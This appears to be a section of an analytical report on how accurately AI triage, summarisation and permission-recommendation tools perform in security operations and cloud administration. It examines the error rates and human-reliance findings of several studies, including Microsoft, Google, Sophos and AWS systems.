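The 70% rule assumes that analysts would misuse raw confidence scores by demanding too much certainty. It made little difference to how many attacks the random forest missed, and the total cost was slightly lower than at 50%.

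The 9% rule cut costs by a factor of about six for one classifier and 15 for the other. This mostly shows that escalating more alerts lowers the total cost when missed attacks cost ten times as much. The proposal's safety rule, which escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, had no effect in the simulation because those alerts were already far above the threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir leave the question of whether analysts would follow such recommendations to a future study. They plan to recruit 25 students and other stand-ins for analysts, plus 15 practitioners. Each participant would triage the same alerts with three displays: one with only a label, one with raw confidence, and one with calibrated confidence, an uncertainty label and a recommendation. The study would record missed attacks, false alarms and decision times.

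Because the third display adds several features at once, the study could not show which of them caused any difference in results, but it could show whether analysts tolerate a low threshold. About ten in eleven alerts that just reach the 9% threshold will be harmless. An analyst who sees many of these may start rejecting the tool's advice to escalate, even though that advice is correct given the costs.

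### Errors in Google's incident summaries

At the end of an investigation, an analyst writes a summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Checking a draft of this summary should be easier than checking a verdict, because the facts are already in the ticket. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now well out of date.

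In the first part, 15 analysts compared the original human summary of each incident with one written entirely by the model. They preferred the human version in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They reported important details missing in 35% of the comparisons and factual errors in 42%. One model summary suggested that security software had blocked malware before it ran, but the malware's first stage had run. Another said a project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket did not mention.

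The analysts' own error-spotting was not perfect either. One complained of "many hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written.

Next, 15 analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing a draft from the model. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%) and typically changed about 27% of the text. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). Analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13.

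Finally, two analysts who had not taken part earlier compared the 75 edited summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the human version in 17. Kramer and colleagues did not count the model's errors that remained in the edited summaries, so it is unclear what share of errors the editing caught or which kinds it missed. An analyst could prefer a fuller, more readable summary that still contained an invented detail.

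The comparison may also exaggerate the model's contribution, because the original summaries date from real incidents, when analysts may have been busier. The same participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch during the experiment, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the final reviewers did not judge those.

Omissions seem the errors most likely to go uncorrected, since nothing in the draft points to them. Analysts added material to many drafts, so they caught some omissions. Noticing them should be easier for the person who investigated the incident, whereas participants were summarising unfamiliar cases. Several participants said that having to check the facts reduced or cancelled the benefit of a draft.

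Checking a draft can also replace useful thinking. One participant valued writing the summary because it let them confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed up every lead. An analyst who edits a good draft might correct all of its facts but miss a gap in the investigation.

### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

The most favourable results come from a study that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran with Dropzone AI, the maker of the investigation agent being tested. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 148 people in security operations and incident response to investigate with ordinary tools or with Dropzone's agent. Everyone investigated an alert about unauthorised access to cloud storage, then one about failed logins that suggested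 an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

| | Ordinary tools | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cloud storage alert | 86% | 97% |
| Accuracy, failed logins | 81% | 85% |
| Fall in completeness from first alert to second | 29% | 16% |

The group with the agent was 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Its accuracy on the second alert was only four points higher, a difference that could easily be chance if the accuracy figures are shares of participants and the two groups were about equal in size.

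Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) advertises a larger accuracy gain of 22–29%. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* describes this as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so it is probably a different measure from the one in the table.

Neither the Cloud Security Alliance summary nor the account in Virtualization Review mentions a test in which the agent gave wrong advice. The study used escalated alerts that needed a person to validate a malicious finding, so an analyst who simply agreed with a correct agent would have scored well. The 15% of answers that were wrong on the second alert could have come from analysts who followed the agent's mistake or who rejected its correct conclusion.

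Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review treats as evidence against over-reliance. But people can feel just as confident after accepting a wrong answer as they do after checking a correct one.

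## Error rates when alerts are closed or acted on automatically

A security tool can also act without an analyst's review. It can close an alert it classifies as harmless, as Microsoft's phishing agent does under resolve-benign, or respond to a malicious one by disconnecting a machine from the network. No one can reject a wrong verdict before it takes effect, so the harm depends on the tool's own errors. For automatic closing, the most important number is the miss rate (or false-negative rate), the share of real attacks whose alerts the tool closes.

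### Learning from analysts' past decisions

Most alerts resemble ones that analysts have already judged, so a program can learn to predict what an analyst would do. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes such a system at Sophos, which monitors its customers' networks.

For each new alert, AACT looks up earlier alerts of the same category and earlier alerts about the same machine or account, and calculates the share of each group that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month. It calculates the category shares both for the customer with the new alert and for all customers together. A classifier combines these shares with other facts, such as how long ago the customer last had this kind of alert, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes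 the alert before any analyst sees it.

In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The analysts' decisions are also used as training data, so that the classifier doesn't learn from its own closures.

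The 1.36% measures disagreement with analysts, not missed attacks. If an analyst would also have dismissed a real attack, closing the alert counts as correct. The product displays AACT's score beside each alert, and the paper doesn't say whether Sophos hid the score from the analysts who checked the sample. If they saw a low score, some may have accepted it, as many analysts in Bono's study accepted wrong "benign" verdicts.

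The denominator of the live figure is also a little unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, the false-negative rate is the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. If the live figure is instead the share of closed alerts that deserved investigation, the miss rate would be nearly 6%. (In the paper's six-month dataset, AACT closed 728,834 alerts and analysts investigated 161,886.)

AACT also repeats analysts' mistakes. If analysts wrongly dismiss the first few alerts from a new kind of attack, the share investigated falls and AACT becomes more likely to close the next ones, so fewer analysts get a chance to notice the error. According to Turcotte and colleagues, nearly all the wrongly closed alerts belonged to incidents that also set off other alerts, which AACT left open. In two known cases it missed the incident completely, both because of analysts' wrong labels.

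Customers report most labelling mistakes, so Sophos can usually correct them before it next trains the classifier. But the live calculation uses analysts' decisions within minutes, before customers have had time to report mistakes. A category of alert that is new to a customer also gets an investigated share of zero, the same as one that analysts always dismiss. The classifier has to use other clues to tell the two apart, such as what analysts did at other customers.

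### Copilot Guided Response and the 2.4% error

Microsoft released an earlier system, Copilot Guided Response, in April 2024. Like AACT, it was a conventional classifier trained on analysts' labels, in this case those of Microsoft's customers. It classified incidents, which are groups of related alerts, as real attacks, false positives or benign triggers. It gave advice and left the decision to the analyst. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, explain that full automation would need something like 99% confidence, which was often impractical.

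The paper's summary reports 87% precision and 41% recall for the triage model, but the 41% is the share of incidents on which the system was confident enough to make a recommendation. Microsoft set the confidence threshold with the aim of making 90% of recommendations correct. In offline tests where the model had to label every incident, its average recall was 86%.

Even that average doesn't show how the model handled real attacks. The table shows the model's results in one region and combines false positives and benign triggers as "harmless".

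| Customers' analysts said | Incidents | Model said attack | Model said harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,149 | 929 | 220 |
| Harmless | 8,011 | 128 | 7,883 |

Freitas and Gharib describe the 220 mislabelled attacks as rare, at 2.4%. That is their share of all 9,160 incidents. As a share of the real attacks, it is 19%. The two figures differ so much because most incidents are harmless:

**overall error rate = base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate**

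Here the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool labels as attacks. If attacks were 1% of incidents, missing half of them would add only half a percentage point to a tool's overall error rate.

The paper also reports that users confirmed 89% of the recommendations they responded to and dismissed the rest. This acceptance rate does not measure how accurate the recommendations were.

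The model that recommended a response scored 0.99 out of 1 in offline tests. Microsoft trained and tested it on alerts where analysts had contained an account, isolated a device or stopped a virtual machine. The score therefore measures how well the model chose an action when one was needed, not how often it would isolate a machine that needed no action. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) contrasts this system with an agent Microsoft has since built, which looks for malicious activity continuously and without prompting.

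### Language-model agents that triage alone

A language-model agent can search the logs and judge each alert on the evidence, so it doesn't need a history of analysts' decisions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested this approach with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts recorded on a test network during a four-day attack. The attack caused 225 of the alerts.

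The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's work. The simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, did best. It wrongly closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), although only about 7% of its verdicts were wrong overall. The worst approach missed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

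The researchers then kept the model and the alerts but changed the procedure to one called AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides or orders another round of searching. AIDA may close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It cost about 11 cents per alert, up from 1.6 cents.

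The reduction in misses probably came mostly from how the first agent searched, including its instruction to treat an empty result as an open question, rather than from the debate between agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50, as many as the full procedure. The other two agents cut false alarms from five to one. In the main test, the third agent overruled the first 31 times, always to dismiss an alert the first had wanted to escalate.

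AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is also partly due to how uniform the attack alerts in the test were. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing 2.2% of attack alerts with no false alarms, although nobody could have written it without knowing the answers. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts about web scanning but only one of the other five, which concerned service scanning and an attacker gaining administrator rights. It did better than those five alerts might suggest in a second scenario with more varied attacks, where it missed one attack alert in 20.

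Results also depended heavily on the model. With the same procedure, Llama 3.1 8B caught 9% of attack alerts and Gemma4 31B caught all of them, though more than a third of the alerts Gemma escalated were harmless.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built by Amazon Web Services on 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, created by reproducing real incident patterns in controlled cloud accounts. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the paper's breakdown by type of attack implies about 69% for the second figure. The rejection rate was lowest for malicious files (48%), where the logs recorded little of what happened inside a machine.

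Begimher and colleagues compare these results with human analysts, who they say detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute the human figures only to "SOC operational data" and give no citation, sample size or measurement method. No analyst took the same test, and ordinary SOC records omit attacks that nobody detected. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agent is better than human analysts.

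In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested agents on investigations recorded in working SOCs. They report that using several specialised agents instead of one cut the "false-positive rate" from 24.9% to 14.2%. But they define this rate using "non-actionable" verdicts that disagree with the correct answer. Taken literally, these are alerts that needed action but that the agent dismissed, so the 14.2% may describe missed threats rather than false alarms.

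### Isolating machines without asking

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated wrong closures, which leave an attacker undisturbed, and wrong isolations, which interrupt someone's work. The simulation used a fictional company of 200 people and systems modelled on those Google has described publicly. During the day and a half measured, 73 attacks began, and detection software raised alerts on 39.

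A person reviewed every alert under one policy, while a language model classified each alert first under the other. If the model labeled an alert "malicious" with at least 80% confidence, the system immediately isolated the machine or account. If the model labeled it "benign", the system closed the alert. All other alerts went to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|
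| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic isolations a day | none | 16 |
| Wrongful isolations a day | not reported | 2 |

Automatic isolation was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks, probably mainly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. If each isolation dealt with one alert, the model closed about 54 of the 76 alerts a day. In a separate test on the same 39 detected attacks, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of them, and the stronger Gemini 4 did so for 12. The speed advantage is also smaller than it looks, because each policy's median covers only the attacks it contained and so leaves out those the model dismissed.

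Raising the confidence required from 80% to 95% barely helped with wrongful isolations, which fell from 2 in 16 to 1.3 in 14.

Canale also simulated the human reviewer, and describes a delay that depends on working hours but no reviewer mistakes. In a test by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts recognised 79% of real attacks. At that rate, the reviewer would contain about 25 attacks instead of 32, still more than 17. The workload is a more serious objection. At ten minutes per alert, 76 reviews take nearly 13 hours a day, compared with one hour for six reviews.

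The simulation also has far too many attacks, about 49 a day for 200 people. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would make about one correct isolation and 14 wrongful ones a week, which few companies would tolerate for long.

Limiting what the model could decide worked better. In another of Canale's configurations, high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. Across three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the model closed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, the model closed four of the 23 attacks left to it, or about 3% of all attacks detected in those periods.

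### Why the miss rates differ so much

| System and test | Attacks as share of cases | Attacks missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Guided Response, one region | 13% | 19% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1, best ordinary approach | 18% | 40% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 18% | 3% | 1.2% |
| SIR-Bench agent | 60% | 3% | 27% |

These error rates differ partly because the systems use different thresholds. The SIR-Bench agent missed about the same small share of attacks as AIDA but escalated harmless cases about 20 times as often. AACT's offline tests show the same trade-off within one classifier. Closing every alert with less than a 50% chance of being investigated missed 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. A lower threshold missed 1.5% but removed only 34% of the alerts still in the queue.

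Training can unintentionally set the threshold below which a model closes alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward that favored closing an alert over sending it for review whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. The sensible threshold in Chowdhury and Tanvir's example was about 9%. After each of four training runs with this reward, the model wrongly closed between 57% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack, up from 36% before training. Canale considers the reward a plausible but unproven explanation for the increase. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger lowered the share from 57% to 43% in one run but barely changed it in another.

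The share of alerts that are real attacks mainly affects how many escalations are false alarms. In SIR-Bench, 60% of cases were attacks, so most of the agent's escalations were right. If only 1% of 10,000 alerts were attacks, the same agent would escalate 97 attacks and more than 2,600 harmless alerts. Its miss rate would still be 2.9%, but analysts would have to review 27 false alarms for each attack.

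The evidence available to a system can matter even more. Three of the studies used recordings from the same family of test networks, built by the Austrian Institute of Technology. AACT, which could see the correct labels of earlier alerts, missed 9% of attack alerts. GPT-4.1 had no labels but could search the logs, and it missed at least 40% before the researchers changed its procedure. The model in *CT0* (2026) had only the alerts' signatures and rough counts. When it could forward a quarter of the alert groups, it forwarded 6% of those linked to attacks. A random quarter would have included about 25% of them, and ranking the groups by number of alerts captured 42%. The studies used different selections of alerts, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gaps are large.

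Finally, tests with reliable answers tend to be tidier than real work. Every false alarm in SIR-Bench contains clear evidence of a harmless explanation, which the agent can find if it looks. At the university SOC, by contrast, none of the logs the AI companion could search showed how common student tunnels were. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses incident cases built from public training exercises, whose solutions are online and may be in the models' training data. Some of the original questions also gave away part of the answer, for example by asking which address had carried out a port scan. The researchers reworded these questions and renamed the files, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

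Testing on familiar types of attack also makes a system look better than it is. Canale's restricted configuration detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks. Most of those misses occurred before the language model had received anything to assess.

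## AI advice on access policies and cloud permissions

Identity administrators decide in advance who may sign in to an organisation's systems and what each account can do. Software now advises them on both decisions. Microsoft has tested one such tool in a randomised trial, and Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer automated advice on permissions. But none of the three companies appears to have published how often administrators follow this advice or how often it is wrong.

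### Sign-in rules and roles

A conditional access policy is a rule about who may sign in, from where and how. One policy might require finance staff to use multifactor authentication (MFA), such as a password and a code from their phone, whenever they sign in from outside the office. Another might block old email programs that can't ask for the code. In an organisation with dozens of overlapping policies, a new employee or application can easily end up covered by none of them.

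Once someone has signed in, the account's permissions determine what it can do. Each permission allows one kind of action, such as reading or deleting a file, and cloud providers bundle permissions into roles. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the Browser role has six permissions, which let someone view the resources in a project, while the Editor role has more than 3,000. Programs also have accounts, called service accounts.

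Under the rule of least privilege, each account should have only the access rights it needs. But whoever sets up a project often doesn't know which rights those are, and granting the broad Editor role saves them from having to work it out.

### The Conditional Access trial

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent checks an organisation's policies once a day. According to Microsoft, it looks for users and applications that no suitable policy covers, and for policies similar enough to merge. By default it can create new policies by itself, but only in report-only mode, which logs what a policy would have done without enforcing it. The agent changes an existing policy only if an administrator approves.

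*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested the agent with 162 identity administrators from the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of whom had more than three years' experience. The study randomly assigned 79 of them to work with the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them. All participants examined the same kind of simulated small organisation and gave their answers in a survey, so nobody changed a live policy. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools.

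| Task | Score without agent | Score with agent | Improvement | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find two policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 | 51% | 60% |
| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 204% | 31% |
| Plan a gradual rollout of a new policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 18% | 37% |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 54% | 45% |
| All four (maximum 4 points) | 1.80 | 2.66 | 48% | 43% |

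All of these differences were statistically significant. The 51% for merging is adjusted for experience; the raw figure is 36%. Overall, the agent group earned 67% of the available points, compared with 45% for the controls.

The 43% time saving compares the agent group's average time with an estimate of how long the controls would have needed to become equally accurate, roughly 70 minutes. That estimate assumes that extra time would have kept improving the controls' scores at a steady rate. The agent group apparently averaged 40 minutes and the controls 62, a difference of 35%.

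The agent helped most with finding missing baseline policies, the basic protections that Microsoft recommends for every organisation. Participants marked which policies on the full list were missing, and were scored by F1. Both groups did badly. Someone who marked every policy as missing would have beaten the control group if at least 9% of the policies were missing, and the agent group if at least 30% were. Bono and colleagues don't give the true share.

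The scores also largely leave out the harm that a bad policy change could do. In the merging task, participants had to write the merged policy but were scored only on whether they picked the right two policies to merge. A merged policy that accidentally let people skip MFA would apparently have earned full marks. In the new-user task, participants only had to choose the right policy and at least half of the right users, with no stated penalty for adding people who should have been exempt. Only in the rollout task, graded by a language model, did participants lose points for disruption, such as starting with a group whose work was critical.

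### Was the agent ever wrong?

Bono and colleagues do not report the agent's own score on the four tasks or how often participants followed its suggestions, and they acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance. In the phishing trial, by contrast, Bono planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them.

The agent's own error rate should have been easy to obtain for at least one task, merging. Participants' answers on that task went through the same evaluation that Microsoft uses for the agent in live operation, so Microsoft presumably has the figure.

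Without a score for the agent's own list of missing policies, the results don't show how many people copied it. If the list was perfect and anyone who ignored it scored like the controls, an average of 0.46 would mean that only about 36% of the group copied it. If the list itself scored 0.46, everyone could have copied it without checking anything.

The new-user task raises the same problem, since 24% of participants failed it even with the agent. If the agent's suggestion was right, these participants rejected it, misread it or never opened it. If it was wrong, the other 76% must have overruled it or found the answer themselves, which seems unlikely when only 49% of the control group succeeded. So the agent was probably right, and some administrators failed to benefit. But this is a guess from averages, and a poor substitute for the rate at which administrators reject correct advice.

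Bono and colleagues suggest that administrators spent less effort searching and more validating suggestions, but they report no measurements of validation to support this.

The trial's predecessor, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), doesn't fill the gap. It gave about half of 181 freelancers access to Security Copilot, an assistant that answers administrators' questions. Those with access were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. But on four multiple-choice questions about the effects of particular device-policy settings, they averaged 2.01 correct answers against 1.80 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An administrator would need to predict such effects to catch a bad suggestion.

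### Suggestions that take effect unless someone objects

Microsoft reports that, in live use, the agent finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month and that 73% of customers using it have made "meaningful improvements" to their security. The 73% is a share of customers, not of suggestions. If each customer received 26 suggestions in a month and an improvement meant acting on at least one, the acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 73%. Customers can also snooze a suggestion for 14 days, which is neither acceptance nor rejection.

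Microsoft's older figures show how much acceptance depends on the default setting. In 2017, after various promotional campaigns, 0.7% of its business customers' monthly users had multifactor authentication (MFA). Microsoft made MFA free in 2018, but a year later the share was only 1.8%. It then began turning on "security defaults", a set of basic protections that includes MFA, for new customers. Microsoft reported in November 2023 that more than 80% of these customers had left the defaults on, as had more than 94% of the existing customers that received them later.

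These percentages are not directly comparable, because the early ones count users and the later ones count organisations. The existing customers were also often small organisations that had never adjusted their security settings, so many may not have noticed the change. Still, it seems clear that far more organisations will keep a protection that is on by default than will turn one on when advised to. Leaving a default on is weak evidence that an administrator considered it and agreed.

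*Act now* (Gupta, 2024) reported that Microsoft had placed ready-made conditional access policies in more than 500,000 organisations in report-only mode, and that over 900,000 users had multifactor authentication because administrators had turned the policies on or customised them. That averages fewer than two users per organisation, but a few large customers could account for most of the users, so the figures don't give an acceptance rate.

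Microsoft had planned to enforce these first policies after 90 days but extended the deadline because customers wanted more time. According to *Managed Policies* (2026), a page of its documentation, Microsoft now turns on a policy left in report-only mode at least 45 days after introducing it, unless the administrator opts out. An administrator who never reads the notices will therefore appear to accept every Microsoft policy but none of Google's permission recommendations.

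### How a permission recommender works

A permission recommender looks for access that an account holds but doesn't seem to need. Google's works in four steps:

1. It compares the permissions in an account's role with those that the account used in the last 90 days.
2. A machine-learning model adds permissions that the account will probably need later. The model has learned from which permissions people tend to use together and which ones Google's own roles contain.
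3. It looks for roles that cover both the used and the predicted permissions. As Yadav and Zhang (2020) explain in *Under the hood*, it ranks these by security risk and picks the least risky. It then proposes replacing the current role or, if the account doesn't seem to need one, removing it.
4. An administrator applies or dismisses the recommendation. Google never applies one automatically, although customers can write programs that do.

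In one of Google's examples, a service account with the Editor role used only four permissions in 90 days, all for handling stored files. The model predicts that the account will also need to look up basic information about its project. Google's tool therefore recommends replacing Editor with a role that gives full control over stored files, which would remove thousands of other permissions.

The second step is there because 90 days of records can be misleading. In *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, Wang and Yadav (2019) give the examples of people who go on vacation and scheduled jobs that rarely run. Customers can have project-level recommendations start after 30 or 60 days of data, which may make them less accurate.

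AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* describes a similar tool, which drafts a replacement policy that omits every action the account did not use during a tracking period.

### A job that runs once a year

Suppose a service account reads archived invoices from a storage bucket every 2 January to prepare the annual accounts. From early April until the job next runs, the 90-day record contains no use of this permission, so it looks unused for about 275 days a year.

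The model might preserve the role if the account does related work in the meantime. Otherwise, the model has no recent activity to use, and the tool will probably propose removing the role. An administrator who applies the recommendation in May won't see a problem until the job fails in January. Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for Cloud Storage buckets* describes an easy way to undo the change, but it works for only 90 days. By January that period will have passed, and someone will have to work out why the job failed and which access it used to have.

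According to Google Cloud's *Role recommendations best practices*, its role recommendation tool never suggests a role that lacks a permission the account used in the last 90 days, but Google can't guarantee that a recommendation won't cut off needed access. The 90-day rule should prevent most immediate breakages. The remaining mistakes will mostly involve rarely used access, so they will tend to surface late.

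AWS gives examples of the same problem. With a 28-day tracking period, the permissions for a month-end backup can look unused just before it runs. A program that sets up storage may look idle afterwards, but without its permissions it can't be used to change or delete that storage. A disaster recovery role is the worst case, because it should look unused nearly all the time and the organisation would discover during a disaster that it had been removed.

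Google suggests that customers who automate the process apply most recommendations automatically but manually review those that remove more than a certain number of permissions. That number indicates the security benefit better than the risk of breaking something. Replacing the Editor role may remove 3,000 permissions that an account has never needed, along with one or two that an invoice job depends on. To judge the risk, an administrator would do better to ask what the account is for and whether it has a seasonal or emergency job.

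### How many recommendations do administrators apply?

Google, AWS and Microsoft don't appear to have published what share of their permission recommendations administrators apply, dismiss or ignore. Yadav and Zhang wrote in 2020 that Google was generating and re-checking hundreds of millions of recommendations a day. They described making the recommendations "safe to apply" as a key aim, but didn't say how many of them customers applied or how many broke something.

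Google probably has some of the data needed to calculate how often operators follow its access recommendations, because its system logs every recommendation that someone applies or dismisses. It doesn't log ignored recommendations this way, so a rate based only on these logs would be too high. Dividing by the daily total of recommendations wouldn't work either, because the same recommendation may reappear every day until someone acts on it. Bulk approval would also distort the rate, since Google Cloud describes how to apply all of a project's recommendations at once.

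Counts of unused permissions don't show that administrators reject advice. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments, found that accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held and that over 60% of accounts had used none in 90 days. These figures may well be accurate, although Microsoft was selling a product to fix the problem.

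Most permissions can remain unused even when administrators accept most recommendations, partly because a few broad roles can dominate the count. Suppose a company has 100 accounts, and each has 3,000 permissions but uses only five. Administrators receive one recommendation per account and apply 90 of them, leaving those accounts with ten permissions each. The other ten accounts still have 3,000 each, so the company's accounts hold 30,900 permissions in total and use 500 of them, or 1.6%.

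Many administrators may never have seen a recommendation. Google's free service covers only the broadest roles, such as Owner and Editor, and customers pay for advice on the rest. Others may have applied every recommendation last month and since created new accounts with too much access. Administrators should also keep some of the permissions in the count, such as one needed for a yearly job.

Excess access is common even before an application goes live. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared what the code does with what the access policy allows in 789 publicly available applications built from small programs that run on AWS on demand. They found that 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two, largely because developers had used wildcards, which grant whole families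 of permissions at once. The study did not look at recommendations, and developers had written the excess into the policies from the start, so the excess is not evidence that anyone rejected advice to remove it.

### What a wrong decision costs

Yeboah-Duako and Datta also show why leftover access matters. One application managed a task list with five small programs. The program that displayed the tasks only had to read them, but its policy also let it change and delete them, so an attacker who took it over could have wiped the list. In 18.8% of applications, unneeded permissions could help an attacker gain still more access.

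An administrator who ignores a correct recommendation leaves this risk in place, but usually nothing happens. If the administrator applies a wrong one, a service breaks, either immediately or when it next needs the permission. Roughly, applying a recommendation is worthwhile if

**chance that the removal is wrong × cost of the outage < chance that an attacker takes over the account × extra damage the access allows**

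Suppose 2% of proposed removals are wrong and each wrong one causes a $20,000 outage. Applying a recommendation costs $400 on average. Suppose also that attackers take over one account in 200 each year. If the unneeded access would let them do an extra $500,000 of damage, leaving it in place costs about $2,500 a year, and the administrator should remove it. If it would add only $10,000, leaving it costs $50 a year, and removing it would take eight years to pay off. These numbers are invented, but they show that ignoring a correct recommendation can be reasonable when the access is fairly harmless.

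These estimates depend heavily on the missing error rate. If 20% of removals were wrong instead of 2%, each removal would cost $4,000 on average, and removing even the dangerous access would take more than a year and a half to pay for itself.

Administrators probably worry more about removing access that someone needs than about leaving excess access in place, because they are more likely to be blamed for it. If a payroll system stops working an hour after a permission change, everyone knows who made the change, but few people will trace an attack two years later to an ignored recommendation. An administrator might therefore ignore advice without doubting its accuracy. By contrast, the analysts who were afraid not to raise an alert with a customer were under pressure to act.

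New sign-in policies involve a similar trade-off, but mistakes are more likely to show immediately. A policy that is too strict can lock out staff at their next login, including the administrators who would have to fix it. Organisations therefore usually exempt a few emergency accounts, and Microsoft's agent flags policies that have no exceptions. Report-only mode also helps by showing administrators whom a policy would block before they enforce it. But like the 90-day record, it can miss infrequent activity. An outside auditor who signs in once a year is unlikely to appear in a 45-day log, and may be locked out on the day of the audit.

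## Automated fixes and infrastructure changes in cloud systems

Storage, network and database settings can leave a cloud system exposed, just as permissions can. Many companies use scanners to look for dangerous settings, and a finding can lead to a ticket, a proposed code change or an automatic fix.

### From an open bucket to a fix

Suppose a developer makes a storage bucket public to share some files and forgets to make it private afterward. A scanner reads the bucket's settings through the cloud provider's API and compares them with a rule, such as "anonymous visitors must not be able to read files". It may also need to check other settings, because an administrator can sometimes block public access for a whole account. If nothing blocks access, the scanner reports a misconfiguration.

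When a cloud storage bucket is open to the public, the simplest response is to file a ticket for its owner to investigate. A tool could also block public access automatically, which takes seconds but may break a website that loads its images from the bucket.

The third option is to change the code. Many companies describe their cloud systems in files, an approach called infrastructure as code, and a program such as Terraform creates or alters resources to match. A tool can propose an edit to these files as a pull request, which takes effect only after someone merges it and the company deploys the new version. This is slower, but the fix is more likely to last, because the next deployment may reopen a bucket that someone closed by hand without changing the code.

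A scanner can correctly identify a setting but wrongly flag it as a problem, since some storage buckets are supposed to be public. *JAF* (2026), which applies AI agents to sorting these findings, explains that telling accidental settings from necessary ones requires knowledge of both the software and its environment. Its examples include broad permissions and weak logins on management pages. Automatically changing a setting that the software needs could cause an outage.

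Companies keep most misconfiguration findings private, so there is little public evidence about how many they fix or how quickly. Pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, provide much better records of how people respond to automated fixes.

### Dependabot's security updates

Most software relies on packages that other people wrote, and a flaw in one package can expose every program that uses it. GitHub's Dependabot compares a project's packages with a database of known vulnerabilities. When it finds a match, it opens a pull request to upgrade the package to a safe version.

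Alfadel, Costa and colleagues studied 13,003 Dependabot security pull requests in JavaScript projects (*On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, 2021). Developers had merged 65% of them, usually within a day. Few of the other 35% were really rejections. A newer pull request had replaced about half of them, so the same fix could count once as refused and once as accepted. In another 30%, the project had already updated the package. Failed tests accounted for only 3.2% of the unmerged pull requests, or about 1% of the total.

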